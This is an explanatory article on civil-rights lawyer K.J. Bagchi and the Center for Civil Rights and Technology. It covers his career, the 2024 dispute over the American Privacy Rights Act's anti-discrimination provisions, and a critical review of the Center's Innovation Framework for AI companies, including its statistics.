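# K.J. Bagchi and the staff of the Center for Civil Rights and Technology

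## Bagchi's career, the Center and its staff

Koustubh "K.J." Bagchi is an American technology-policy lawyer. In 2023 he became vice president of the Center for Civil Rights and Technology ("the Center"), a research and advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that works on how artificial intelligence, data collection, online platforms and internet access affect civil rights. Before joining the Center, he worked for elected officials, an Asian American civil rights group, a think tank and a technology industry association. By 2026 Alejandra Montoya-Boyer held the vice president's post.

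Two sister organizations run the Center together: the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights ("the Leadership Conference") and the Leadership Conference Education Fund. The Leadership Conference is a coalition of more than 240 national organizations. It has coordinated national lobbying for every major civil rights law since 1957, according to its job description for Bagchi's post, *Vice President, Center for Civil Rights and Technology*. The Education Fund, founded in 1969, handles research and public education.

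Much of the evidence about what Bagchi argued comes from letters, regulatory comments and press statements that state an organization's position, and it is often impossible to tell who wrote them.

### Why the Leadership Conference set up the Center

The Leadership Conference Education Fund launched the Center on September 7, 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Maya Wiley, who leads both parent organizations, called AI, and generative AI in particular, an inflection point for the country. She wanted the Center to examine how AI would affect civil rights and to recommend policy, and she warned that bad actors could use the technology for disinformation, deepfakes and discrimination. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, joined as Wiley's senior adviser. Nelson argued that turning values into institutions and working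 policies is arguably harder than building the technology.

The plan had four parts: lobbying to make civil rights a core issue in AI legislation, publishing papers and teaching materials, forming an advisory group, and holding public meetings. The Education Fund wanted technology companies to take part along with civil rights groups, unions and academics.

In the job description, the Leadership Conference asked the new vice president to absorb its existing Media & Technology Program into the Center. The vice president would also manage policy proposals to put into practice the principles of the AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding 2022 White House document. Other duties included writing or editing position papers, public comments and coalition letters, and representing the Center in public alongside Wiley. Readers of a coalition letter cannot tell whether the vice president drafted it or only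 approved it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Two legal ideas recur in the Center's work. The first, *disparate treatment*, means treating similar people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. For example, in comments to a federal agency, Asian Americans Advancing Justice-AAJC (2018) and four other groups cited criticism of Facebook for letting advertisers target audiences in ways that kept housing ads from African Americans, Latinos and Asian Americans. A landlord who uses such targeting to hide an apartment ad from Black users is treating them differently because of their race.

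*Disparate impact* means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule or system that looks neutral. The classic American case is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. A North Carolina utility required diplomas and aptitude tests for its better-paid jobs. These requirements shut out Black workers at much higher rates than white workers, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to job performance.

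The second idea matters a lot for software. A hiring program with no field for race can still reject Black applicants more often, because a home address or a school can stand in for race. This can happen without anyone intending it, so a ban on disparate treatment alone may not cover it.

### Early jobs in government and politics

Bagchi grew up in Reno, Nevada, studied biopsychology at the University of California, Davis, and then earned a law degree at Seattle University, according to New America. He then advised members of the Washington State Senate and worked as legislative counsel to a D.C. councilmember and to Mike Honda, a Democratic congressman from California. He had drafted bills on juvenile justice, immigration and consumer protection, according to *Koustubh "K.J." Bagchi*, a 2019 SXSW speaker biography.

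His published biographies give no dates for these three jobs. The state senate work probably came first, since he studied law in Seattle and had lived in Washington, D.C., for almost a decade by late 2021. The order of the D.C. council and Honda jobs is unclear. The detail about his time in Washington comes from *Koustubh “K.J.” Bagchi*, a speaker page by the League of United Latin American Citizens, which also lists party work from before he moved into civil society. He led Asian American, Pacific Islander and small business engagement at the Democratic National Committee, and held development posts at the AAPI Victory Fund and on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign.

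### Asian Americans Advancing Justice

At Asian Americans Advancing Justice (AAJC), a national civil rights organization, Bagchi led the re-establishment of the technology, telecommunications and media program. In *Breaking Down Barriers*, an interview in Asian American Policy Review, the group's president, John Yang, said people ask why a civil rights organization works on telecommunications. He answered that people now find jobs, homes and loans through the internet, so access to that technology is a civil rights issue, as employment, housing and banking are.

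The best-documented work from Bagchi's time there concerns Lifeline, a federal program that gives low-income households a discount on phone or broadband service. In May 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed a single budget cap on all the Universal Service Fund programs, including Lifeline. AAJC and two partner groups objected that August in joint comments, which one of the partners, the Filipina Women's Network, posted online as *Federal Universal Service Fund is Integral to AAPI Communities* (2019). The three organizations signed the comments and listed Bagchi as the contact for questions, so he probably worked on them, though he may not have written them.

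The groups mainly argued that averages hide the needs of some ethnic groups. Surveys appeared to show that Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders had better internet access than other communities of color, but most pooled people with origins in more than 20 countries, reached only proficient English speakers and took place online, which excluded people without a connection. Education, poverty and English proficiency varied widely by ethnic group. About 4.5% of Japanese Americans had not finished high school, compared with 47% of Burmese Americans. The poverty rate was 6.6% among Filipino Americans and 29.3% among Burmese Americans. Half of Vietnamese Americans had limited English, compared with a fifth of Indian Americans.

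The groups inferred from these numbers that many households probably lacked internet access and that a cap would shut some of them out. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because the groups used education, poverty and language as proxies and had no direct measure of internet access by ethnicity. It was also not obvious that a cap would limit Lifeline, because the program was shrinking. Only 28% of eligible households took part in 2017, and subscribers fell from about 10.7 million that year to just over 9 million in 2018. The groups' answer, which they took from two allied organizations, was that a shared cap could make the programs compete for money, so growth in the others might leave less for Lifeline. This is close to disparate impact reasoning, applied to a budget rule that doesn't mention race, though the groups made no such legal claim.

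AAJC also worked with a congressional office on a letter to the FCC chairman (AAJC, 2019). A letter on Lifeline in the FCC's files cites the three groups' comments.

The organization's privacy work is harder to connect to Bagchi. No individual signed the 2018 comments with the Facebook example, and he may not yet have joined. In those comments, AAJC and its partners called privacy a human and civil right. They wanted privacy notices that translation software could read and a ban on certain harmful uses of data, regardless of who collected it. They left enforcement to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would gain new powers to write rules and impose fines. They did not ask for a private right of action, which would let harmed people sue for themselves. AAJC's *Letters to Congress on Digital Privacy* (2019) describes letters it sent to House and Senate committees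 that April, asking for protections for Asian American communities and especially for people with limited English. New America later named consumer privacy as part of Bagchi's major work at AAJC, so he presumably contributed to some of this.

### New America's Open Technology Institute

Bagchi's next employer was the Open Technology Institute, the technology-policy program of the think tank New America, where he was senior policy counsel for platform accountability and privacy. A paper from 2020 shows his views more directly than the AAJC filings do, because he is one of its seven named authors. (He comes first, but the order is alphabetical.)

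States were turning to phone apps to help with contact tracing, the work of finding people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Bagchi, Bannan and colleagues gave these apps a lukewarm endorsement in *Digital Tools for COVID-19 Contact Tracing*. They wrote that tools relying only on Bluetooth might be useful where health authorities lacked the staff to trace contacts by hand, provided the tools had proper safeguards. Bluetooth can register that two phones were close together without recording where their owners were.

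Besides raising privacy concerns, the paper objected that some communities had little trust in government and that people with limited access to technology were unlikely to have the apps at all. So it asked officials to work with community organizations and make separate efforts to reach the people whom apps would miss, and it called for a comprehensive privacy law with effective enforcement. AAJC had raised the same concern about people being left out over Lifeline.

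### Chamber of Progress

By December 2021 Bagchi was senior director of federal public policy at Chamber of Progress, an industry association with technology companies as partners. A 2025 article incorrectly reports that he joined that year. He later became vice president of technology policy, the title given in The CGO's *Koustubh Bagchi*, another speaker-style biography. Adam Kovacevich, the association's founder and a longtime Democratic political aide, introduced it to Maine legislators as "a new center-left tech industry coalition" in the *Testimony of Adam Kovacevich* (2021).

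Little is known about what Bagchi himself argued there. LULAC put him on a panel about free speech and online platforms in December 2021, but no signed article or quoted statement from his time at the association has been found. The comparison with his later work therefore has to be between two organizations, which reveals less about his own views.

Chamber of Progress wanted Congress to pass a federal privacy law, provided that the advertising-supported internet stayed accessible to everyone. The Center also wants federal privacy protections. In a letter opposing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Montoya-Boyer asked on the Center's behalf for limits on the personal data that companies collect and use, and for independent audits of their compliance. Much online advertising depends on collecting a lot of data about people, so these demands could conflict with Chamber of Progress's condition.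 The Center also focused on what a privacy law should contain in the debate over the 2024 federal privacy bill.

Chamber of Progress and the Center are not clearly opposed on platform liability. Chamber of Progress defended Section 230, the federal provision that shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, and opposed bills in Florida, California and Texas that it saw as eroding platforms' right to moderate content. Tech Policy Press' contributor biography *Koustubh (K.J) Bagchi* lists "platform accountability" among the Center's subjects, and Montoya-Boyer's letter calls for holding companies accountable for the technology they create. Someone could consistently support both Section 230 and the letter, because Section 230 is about users' posts and the letter is about AI systems that companies build.

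The sharpest difference appeared only after Bagchi had left, when Colorado was reconsidering its 2024 law on AI. Kouri Marshall of Chamber of Progress argued that the state's existing civil rights protections already applied to algorithms, and that legislators should close any loopholes sector by sector and at a minimum delay the law. Nothing connects Bagchi to Marshall's position.

On November 6, 2023, the Leadership Conference announced his appointment to the Center along with three other executive appointments. It presented his Chamber of Progress job as part of his experience and gave no reason for the move. At least one of the Center's first fellows also had an industry background.

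### The staff and the first convening

Frank Torres, the Center's civil rights and technology fellow, had spent nearly 20 years at Microsoft, where he was director of public policy in the Office of Responsible AI. Before that he worked on privacy and financial services at the advocacy group Consumers Union. Dave Toomey, the voting rights and technology fellow, had been a Senate aide, an official at the FCC and the director of federal policy at a technology trade association. Both biographies come from the speaker list for The Leadership Conference's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology Convening*.

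Jonathan Walter, senior policy counsel, handles policy and legal questions. Madeline Chawla, a senior manager whose previous employers include the advocacy group Common Cause, works on AI, disinformation, digital security and holding technology companies accountable, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Madeline Chawla*. Montoya-Boyer was senior director before she became vice president. Earlier in her career, she worked mostly in economic policy, including on the racial wealth gap as director of policy at Prosperity Now.

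The convening took place in Washington on February 13, 2024. The Leadership Conference's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology Convening* (2024) gives the agenda and lists Frank Nolan as the contact for questions. Bagchi gave the welcome. Torres then moderated a panel on how to regulate AI, Toomey moderated one on elections, and Wiley moderated one on workers' rights. Bagchi moderated the last panel, on urgent AI problems for democracy that year, and its speakers included Wiley and Bagchi's former boss, John Yang.

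The keynote speakers came from government: Representative Yvette Clarke, FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, and Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The organization had promised to bring in the private sector, but the only panelist from a technology company was Jenn Taylor Hodges of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

### The advisory council and the record of testimony

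Six of the convening's panelists are among the 14 members listed in The Leadership Conference's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology Advisory Council*. Five members lead civil rights organizations or a union, and another five are computer scientists, including Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems. Nelson, Sorelle Friedler, Rashida Richardson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian all served in the Biden White House's science and technology office, and Venkatasubramanian helped write the AI Bill of Rights.

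Several council members have testified before Congress. Seny Kamara, a computer scientist, spoke to House committees in 2019 about privacy and fairness in the use of big data and in 2021 about the possible disparate impact of very powerful computers. Spencer Overton, a law professor, testified four times between 2020 and 2023 on online disinformation and deepfakes. Damon Hewitt, testifying as president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, told a Senate hearing that developers should assess AI systems for bias before and after deployment. Council members advise the Center but do not work for it, so they were not testifying on its behalf.

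A search found no testimony to Congress by Bagchi or the Center's staff. It did not cover federal agencies, state legislatures or city councils, where they may have testified. The Center's parent organization, The Leadership Conference, does send lawmakers its views in writing, for example in its *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026).

### The change of leadership

Bagchi's last dated statement under his title is from May 2025, when the Center published its Innovation Framework, a guide for companies that fund, build or use AI. The first sign of a successor is a 2026 National Fair Housing Alliance speaker biography that lists Montoya-Boyer as vice president of the Center. Bagchi therefore probably left between those dates. No announcement of his departure or record of what he did next has turned up.

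However, one official page, The Leadership Conference's *Koustubh “K.J.” Bagchi*, still listed him as vice president in August 2026. Its text is almost word for word the biography from the November 2023 announcement, so most likely nobody had updated it.

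## Privacy as a civil right

The Center and its allies often say that "privacy rights are civil rights," a slogan that reflects an argument about what a privacy law should contain. The biggest test of that argument was a dispute in June 2024 over a federal bill, the American Privacy Rights Act.

### The argument

The argument starts with companies using personal data to make decisions about people. In the Leadership Conference's *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024), civil rights groups pointed to decisions about mortgages, school places and jobs. *Data Privacy and AI Safeguards Are Essential to Protect Civil Rights*, by the Center's fellow Frank Torres, gives examples of such decisions going wrong. Amazon, for instance, trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and the tool marked down women's résumés.

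Leaving race or sex out of the data doesn't solve this, because other data can stand in for them. Companies can also infer disability, religion or sexual orientation from information that people gave for some other purpose.

The person affected often can't see any of this. The American Bazaar reported that Bagchi said on the podcast "Regulating AI" in 2025 that if a job rejection arrives by email at 3 a.m., it's hard to tell whether the reason was something a system detected on the résumé.

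That applicant has very little evidence. The hour suggests that software sent the email, but a recruiter could have made the decision in the afternoon and scheduled the message. To prove disparate treatment, the applicant would need evidence that the employer treated similar candidates of another race or sex better. According to the ACLU of Oregon, a disparate impact claim requires statistics showing that the software disproportionately harms a protected group, and evidence that a less discriminatory practice exists. One rejected person can't calculate a rejection rate, because the employer or the software company has the data. AI companies sometimes refuse to disclose their algorithms, claiming that they are trade secrets.

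The Center concludes that a privacy law needs its own ban on discriminatory uses of data, but its premises don't fully support that conclusion. If applicants can't see how software judged them, they would be just as unable to prove a violation under a new ban. Besides the ban, they would need someone to test the software and disclose the results.

In *Civil Rights Advocates Decry Removal of Civil Rights Protections in APRA*, a Leadership Conference task force added a historical argument by citing *NAACP v. Alabama*, the 1958 case in which the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership lists. In that case, privacy protected civil rights campaigners from a state government, and the case has little bearing on how a company scores job applicants. The task force made a better point when it said that people denied an opportunity take little comfort in being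 denied it privately. A company can keep data secure and still use it to turn people away.

### What Section 113 required

Two committee chairs, Republican Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell, released the first draft of the bill in April 2024. Its civil rights section, later numbered 113, barred companies from using personal data in a way that discriminated by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability in access to goods or services. Companies could still test their own systems for bias or try to widen a pool of applicants.

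The section also required companies to test their algorithms. It placed the heaviest duties on "large data holders," companies with at least $250 million in annual revenue and data on more than 5 million people, or sensitive data on more than 200,000. If they used an algorithm that posed a consequential risk of harm, they had to assess it every year. DLA Piper's *Congressional Federal Data Privacy Proposal sets broad mandates for AI* (2024) explains that an assessment had to describe the algorithm's purpose, training data and outputs, and the steps taken to reduce discriminatory effects. Companies that designed algorithms for important decisions had to evaluate them before deployment. Under the May version, they had to hire a certified independent auditor or share the evaluation with a federal agency, according to the Center's *Snapshot* (2024).

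A separate section let people opt out of algorithmic decisions about housing, jobs, education, health care, insurance and credit. Bagchi's applicant would have learned beforehand that an algorithm was involved and could have opted out.

### The dispute of June 2024

A new draft appeared on June 20 without either section. The two sections had taken up 13 of the previous draft's 174 pages, according to The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed*. The Center's *Snapshot* places the deletion after the bill's formal introduction on June 25, which can't be right, since the task force had already protested it on June 21.

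Spokespeople for McMorris Rodgers and Frank Pallone, the House committee's senior Democrat, did not respond to The Record's questions. Joe Jones of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought the likely cause was "horse trading" and noted that Pallone now seemed to support the bill. A trade is plausible because private lawsuits, a Democratic priority, stayed in the text, but neither lawmaker confirmed one.

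Fifty-six organizations, including two of Bagchi's former employers (AAJC and the Open Technology Institute), wrote to both lawmakers on June 25. They asked the committee to postpone its markup, the session for amending and voting on a bill, and to restore the deleted provisions. They said the bill should not advance otherwise. They complained that the drafters had not consulted anyone affected or studied how the deletion would change the bill. The letter lists Jonathan Walter as the Leadership Conference's contact and does not mention Bagchi.

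The committee canceled the markup on June 27, minutes before it was due to start. Bagchi welcomed the cancellation in a statement under his own name, *House Energy and Commerce Leadership Heed Calls from Civil Rights Leaders*. He said civil rights advocates had won a ban on discriminatory data use and a private right of action in earlier drafts, with bipartisan support. He blamed "bad actors who equate anti-discrimination to anti-innovation" for the change from those drafts.

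Bagchi also asked Congress to cover sexual orientation and gender identity, which the earlier drafts had left out. Courts might have read "sex" to include both, as the Supreme Court did for employment law in 2020, but naming them would have settled the question.

### Did the committee heed civil rights groups?

The press release's headline credits civil rights leaders with the cancellation. Bagchi was more careful, saying that the groups had asked for a postponement and that he was happy to see one.

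Most reporting linked the markup's cancellation to House Republican leaders. The Hill's *Data privacy bill markup canceled after House leadership opposition* reported that Majority Leader Steve Scalise had objected to the private right of action. On the eve of the markup, Scalise and Speaker Mike Johnson met with the committee's Republicans but excluded McMorris Rodgers, according to IAPP's summary of a Punchbowl News report. Axios (2024) described attacks from House leadership and industry. Pallone, one of the two people who had supposedly heeded the civil rights groups, called the Republican leaders' interference "outrageous."

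The committee also dropped the ten other bills on that day's agenda, including one on children's online safety, and did not restore Section 113. Both facts are hard to reconcile with the headline. Civil rights groups may still have contributed, since The Record's *As backlash mounts, data privacy bill markup is canceled* named them alongside Republican leaders as opponents. But the Republican leaders had different aims and disliked the private right of action, which Bagchi counted as a victory.

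By September the Center had changed its account. Its *Snapshot* said the committee reportedly pulled the bill because both advocacy groups and corporations opposed it. This version is more accurate, but it still leaves out the Republican leaders.

### Objections to the provisions

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, criticized the bill's algorithm rules and its private right of action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). Some Republicans also worried about the bill's effects on smaller companies.

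The drafters had already made concessions on cost. Only large data holders had to carry out the full assessments, and small businesses were exempt from most of the bill. The opt-out was a bigger problem because the April draft applied it to small businesses too. The May version excused companies from offering an opt-out when it would be prohibitively expensive or technically impracticable. This helps with cost, but a company could perhaps escape the duty by choosing a system that made opting out expensive.

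The objection to private lawsuits concerned the whole bill. The bill allowed them only for certain violations and generally required people to notify a company before suing. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, defended such compromises in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises* (2026), arguing that a privacy law is only as effective as its enforcement. But his example of Texas, where a well-funded attorney general vigorously enforces a fairly weak law, suggests that private lawsuits aren't the only way to enforce a privacy law.

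The most serious objection to the ban is that it repeats existing law. Federal law already prohibits discrimination in employment, housing and credit, and in 2023 the federal employment discrimination agency confirmed that this applies to hiring algorithms. MacCleery (2024), in *US Congress Must Restore Fairness Protections to Privacy Bill*, replied that such laws cover only a few key areas and are poorly enforced even there. This reply is strong for online goods and services, where federal protection has large gaps, but weaker for Bagchi's applicant, whom employment law already protects. The assessments and the opt-out would have mattered much more to that applicant than the ban.

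### Federal bills in 2026

The 2024 bill never became law. In April 2026, House Republicans introduced another, the SECURE Data Act. It would let people correct or delete their data and opt out of data sales, targeted advertising and some automated profiling. Companies could collect the data reasonably necessary for whatever purposes they disclosed. The bill includes no private right of action and would override state laws related to its provisions.

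Null wrote that the bill's civil rights language merely restates that illegal discrimination is illegal. He warned that the preemption clause could override state civil rights laws. Pallone raised a similar concern at a June hearing, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Supporters said that businesses needed one national standard and that people in states without privacy laws would gain protection.

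Montoya-Boyer opposed the bill in *Leadership Conference Letter to Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Subcommittee* (2026), which repeats a long passage from the 2024 coalition letter. She objected that the bill relies on people reading and accepting privacy notices, and that its definition of sensitive data excludes inferences. She also wrote that it "will allow algorithmic discrimination." That is a fair complaint if she means that the bill adds no new ban, but the bill would not legalize discrimination, since existing federal bans would remain.

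The bill had 11 sponsors, all Republicans, and was still in committee in late August, according to LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026). In Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026), a privacy expert called the chance of any comprehensive privacy law passing in 2026 "vanishingly small".

Jones predicted in 2024 that the deleted language would turn up in other legislation, and it largely has. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey and four colleagues introduced in December 2025, covers AI rather than privacy in general. The House version would ban disparate impact, require evaluations before deployment and let people sue, according to AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), a machine-generated summary.

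### The count of state laws

In June 2026 the Center still said on its website that 19 states had comprehensive privacy laws and that only two banned discriminatory uses of data. The count comes from a survey described in the Leadership Conference's *Survey Shows 132M People of Color Unprotected Against Data-Driven Discrimination in U.S* (2024). The Center asked whether each state had a comprehensive law and whether that law explicitly prohibited using personal data to discriminate, and only Maryland and Minnesota met both criteria.

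The total is out of date. Roll Call reported a total of 22 states in June 2026, and Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama have recently enacted laws that take effect in 2027. The Center's figure of 132.59 million "unprotected" people of color appears to count every person of color living outside Maryland and Minnesota, but ordinary civil rights law still protects them when they apply for a job, a home or a loan.

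### Government data

In 2025 the Center took up the government's use of personal data. The 2024 bill would not have covered this use because it exempted government agencies.

The Center published material on the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, in March 2025, and on DOGE and immigration in May. In July it addressed federal efforts to get data from state-run programs. In December it filed comments on the proposed expansion of SAVE, a federal database that agencies use to check immigration status, and published a piece on federal attempts to obtain voter data. Its 2026 work includes a February letter about government surveillance to a Senate committee and an April coalition letter on Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications, sometimes including messages from Americans, without individual warrants.

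*NAACP v. Alabama* is a much better precedent for this work than for the dispute over company algorithms because, as in that case, the worry is what a government might do with information about people.

DOGE has since ceased operations, but Congress is still debating its actions. On December 3, 2026, Representative April McClain Delaney introduced the Federal Data Stewardship Act, which would strengthen the Privacy Act of 1974, the main law governing how federal agencies handle personal records. Her office's *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026) says DOGE employees accessed and shared sensitive data from agencies including the Social Security Administration and the Internal Revenue Service. The bill would let courts order the government to stop improper sharing. Her office's summary does not mention a ban on discriminatory uses of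 the data.

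## What the Center asks of companies that build and use AI

Congress has passed neither a comprehensive privacy law nor the AI Civil Rights Act, so the Center has also asked companies to act voluntarily. It makes its main request in *The Innovation Framework*, its guide for companies, published on May 29, 2025. In the Center's launch statement, Bagchi said companies could start using the guide immediately, without waiting for the federal government to act.

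### What counts as innovation

The guide's name comes from an idea that Bagchi often repeated. "AI is only innovative if it can be trusted," he said at the launch. He had applied the same idea to research funding in September 2024, when a House committee approved the Expanding AI Voices Act, which would fund AI research at historically Black colleges, tribal colleges and other minority-serving institutions. In *The Center for Civil Rights and Tech Celebrates Advancement of Expanding AI*, he said "innovation isn't real until it includes all of us." He also complained that none of the nine AI bills approved that day contained civil rights safeguards.

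This makes more sense as a moral claim, that companies deserve no credit for a new product that treats people unfairly. As a description of how people use the word "innovation," it is wrong, because a hiring program can be new, profitable and discriminatory. Sales figures and other evidence can't prove or refute the moral claim, but evidence can show that such products exist and whom they harm. There is plenty of that evidence, including the health care algorithm discussed below.

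The Center also claims that fairer systems are better for business because they are more accurate, competitive and trusted. The Framework argues that a system that judges people by identity instead of merit will miss good customers and advance weaker job candidates. This is plausible for a tool like Amazon's, which marked down women's résumés.

But fairness and accuracy can conflict. Suppose that people with criminal convictions are slightly more likely to miss rent payments. A landlord who rejects all of them might have fewer missed payments, but would also shut out many Black applicants who would have paid. The Framework gives conviction screening as an example of disparate impact. It accepts that business necessity can justify some disparities and that limiting the use of data may mean a product loses some features, so it doesn't support the view that fairness is always good for business.

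Whether fairness is profitable also depends on who a mistake harms. A landlord with ten applicants for one apartment loses little by wrongly rejecting one of them, because another will rent it.

There is little evidence on trust. The Center for Civil Rights and Technology's *New Poll Shows Overwhelming Support for Policies Preventing AI Discrimination and Bias* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 adults that May. Three quarters wanted companies to prove that the AI they use for decisions about jobs, loans and housing doesn't discriminate, and 66% supported testing for bias before use. The survey is good evidence that people support regulation but weak evidence of what they buy, and job applicants don't choose the employer's software.

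Bagchi and Montoya-Boyer also presented fairness as a way to beat foreign competitors. When the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan and an order against "woke AI" in July 2025, Montoya-Boyer said in a statement that American dominance in AI required products that work (Center for Civil Rights and Technology, 2025). She repeated the business claim in September 2026, calling civil rights "a catalyst for growth" in her introduction to the essays in *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026). None of these statements includes a figure for growth or sales.

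### How the Center made the Framework

Before the Center existed, the Leadership Conference held off-the-record workshops with technology companies from July 2021 to March 2023 about hiring tools, lending, and data and surveillance in criminal justice. The Center's *Civil Rights Dialogues for a More Responsible Tech Sector* (2025) reports that almost all the companies were eager to talk but follow-up was often slow, and warns that "Ready to talk does not mean ready to change." Companies' civil rights teams often couldn't influence product design, and advocacy groups often lacked the capacity to check whether companies kept their promises.

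The paper recommended that advocates develop a set of practices for companies to adopt, and that they praise good conduct as well as shame bad conduct. The Framework does both, and its case studies include praise for Airbnb, Apple, Google and Anthropic.

Work on the Framework began in earnest in the fall of 2024. That October the Center discussed an outline with a small group from industry and civil society. It also held feedback sessions with civil rights groups, its advisory council and unnamed individual companies. Kasia Chmielinski, whom the acknowledgments list separately from the Center's staff, wrote the text. Bagchi, Montoya-Boyer, Torres, Walter and two colleagues assisted, so the Framework is not a statement of Bagchi's personal views.

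Torres, who had retired from Microsoft in 2020, presented it on the day of its release in a Tech Policy Press podcast, *Considering a New 'Civil Rights Approach to AI'* (2025). He and the host, Justin Hendrix, discussed the ideas behind it and the Center's dealings with industry.

### Values and pillars

The Framework has four values:

- **Civil and human rights by design.** Companies should build in privacy, accessibility and nondiscrimination from the start. They should never build some systems, such as surveillance aimed at Black and Brown communities.
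- **AI is a tool, not the solution.** An algorithm that distributes public money can't fix a shortage of money.
- **Humans are integral to AI.** A person should be responsible for decisions that could affect individuals.
- **Innovation must be sustainable.** This covers effects on workers and society as well as on the environment.

Ten "pillars" turn the values into tasks, arranged by the phases of a product's life.

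| Phase | Pillar | What the company should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Envisioning | 1. Identify appropriate use cases | Decide what the system is for and whether AI suits the job |
| Envisioning | 2. Center historically marginalized users | Plan for the people most at risk before the "ideal" user |
| Design | 3. Co-design with communities | Consult affected people and pay them for their time |
| Training and development | 4. Set norms and standards around build processes | Document the work and give outside auditors access |
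| Training and development | 5. Create and use representative data | Match the data to the intended use |
| Training and development | 6. Protect sensitive data | Collect only what the purpose requires, and get consent |
| Training and development | 7. Assess for bias and discriminatory impacts | Test before and after deployment |
| Deployment and production | 8. Close the feedback loop | Show the communities what the company built and ask if it works |
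| Deployment and production | 9. Integrate clear mechanisms for accountability | Name someone who can explain, pause or shut down the system |
| Deployment and production | 10. Monitor and improve consistently | Watch for errors and changing conditions |

Under the first pillar, developers should state what a system can and cannot do, and should not license it for other uses. A company should not deploy AI if it is a poor technical fit or if using it would violate civil rights.

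The sixth pillar has the most demanding rule, which is that companies should train AI on private personal data only if the person has opted in. This could be a huge change for a model trained on a large part of the internet, depending on what "private" covers, which the Framework doesn't define. The rule could also work against the fifth pillar. If members of some groups opt in less often, perhaps because they have good reasons to distrust companies, the data will represent them badly.

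Testing for bias raises a similar problem, because a company can't compare results by race without data on race. The Framework's example is Apple's digital ID feature. Users can volunteer details such as their age, sex and apparent skin tone, and Apple combines the anonymized data to check whether identity verification fails more often for some groups. This protects privacy, though users who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

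Under the seventh pillar, the developer assesses the algorithm's design before deployment, and the deployer assesses how it plans to use the system. After deployment, the deployer checks whether unjustified harm occurred, and the developer uses the deployer's feedback to reevaluate the design. If they can't mitigate the harm, they should move to decommission the system. But the Framework doesn't set a threshold for disparities or say who decides that mitigation has failed. In practice the company would decide, and it loses money by shutting the system down.

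The accountability pillar is weaker than it first appears. Companies "must" have internal accountability structures, but further mechanisms merely "can include" access for outside testers and recourse for people the system has harmed. The Center has asked Congress for much more, including the right to sue.

### The Airbnb figures

The Framework praises Project Lighthouse, which Airbnb developed in 2020 to measure racial differences in how often guests succeed in booking a stay. At first, the success rate was 91.4% for Black guests and 94.1% for white guests, a gap of 2.7 percentage points.

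Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a selection rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of disparate impact. The rule doesn't apply to Airbnb's guests, who aren't job applicants, but it is a useful comparison. Four-fifths of 94.1% is about 75.3%, so Airbnb would have passed even if almost a quarter of Black guests' attempts had failed.

Black guests failed 8.6% of the time and white guests 5.9%, so Black guests failed about 46% more often. Over a million attempts by Black guests, that gap would mean 27,000 extra failures. When nearly everyone succeeds, the ratio of success rates stays close to 1 even if one group fails much more often. The four-fifths rule is therefore a poor guide for a service that accepts most people.

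This is also the Framework's best example for the business claim, because Airbnb earns money when bookings go through.

By 2023 every group's success rate had risen above 94%, although disparities remained, so Black guests' failure rate must have fallen from 8.6% to under 6%, a real improvement. The Framework claims in a heading that the tool "Reduces Bias Over Time," but the text doesn't give the new gap. If white guests' success rate rose just as much, the gap didn't shrink. The Framework also doesn't show that Project Lighthouse caused the improvement, or cite any measure of the consumer trust that it credits to such programs.

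The four-fifths rule may not last much longer at the federal level. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, according to NT Lakis. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment discrimination law. The National Law Review reported that the federal employment discrimination agency then planned to rescind its part of the Guidelines, with final action projected for November. The Framework sets no numerical threshold, so a company that wanted one would have to choose its own.

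### Two of the Framework's statistics

The Framework describes a health care algorithm "used to manage care for 200 million Americans" that underestimated Black patients' needs. The algorithm used past health care costs as a stand-in for health, and Black patients had less access to care. As a result, they had to be sicker than white patients to get the same referrals.

The endnote for this claim is missing, but the details match a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. They studied one commercial algorithm, using data from one academic hospital. The 200 million figure was an industry estimate of how many people all tools of this type covered each year, so the Framework overstates how many people this algorithm covered.

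The Framework's other figure, an 84% reduction in bias, is correct, but the case doesn't really illustrate the pillar on representative data. The researchers reduced the bias by changing what the algorithm predicted, from cost alone to a combination of cost and health. Adding more Black patients to the data would not have fixed the bias, because the algorithm would still have predicted cost.

The figures for Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, are more misleading. The Framework reports error rates "in up to 80 percent of transcriptions," with nearly 40% of the inaccuracies harmful or concerning. These numbers come from different studies. The 80% figure is from a 2024 Associated Press article, in which a researcher studying public meetings said he found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected. The 40% figure is from *Careless Whisper* (2024), in which Allison Koenecke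 and colleagues found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of audio segments and classified 38% of those inventions as harmful.

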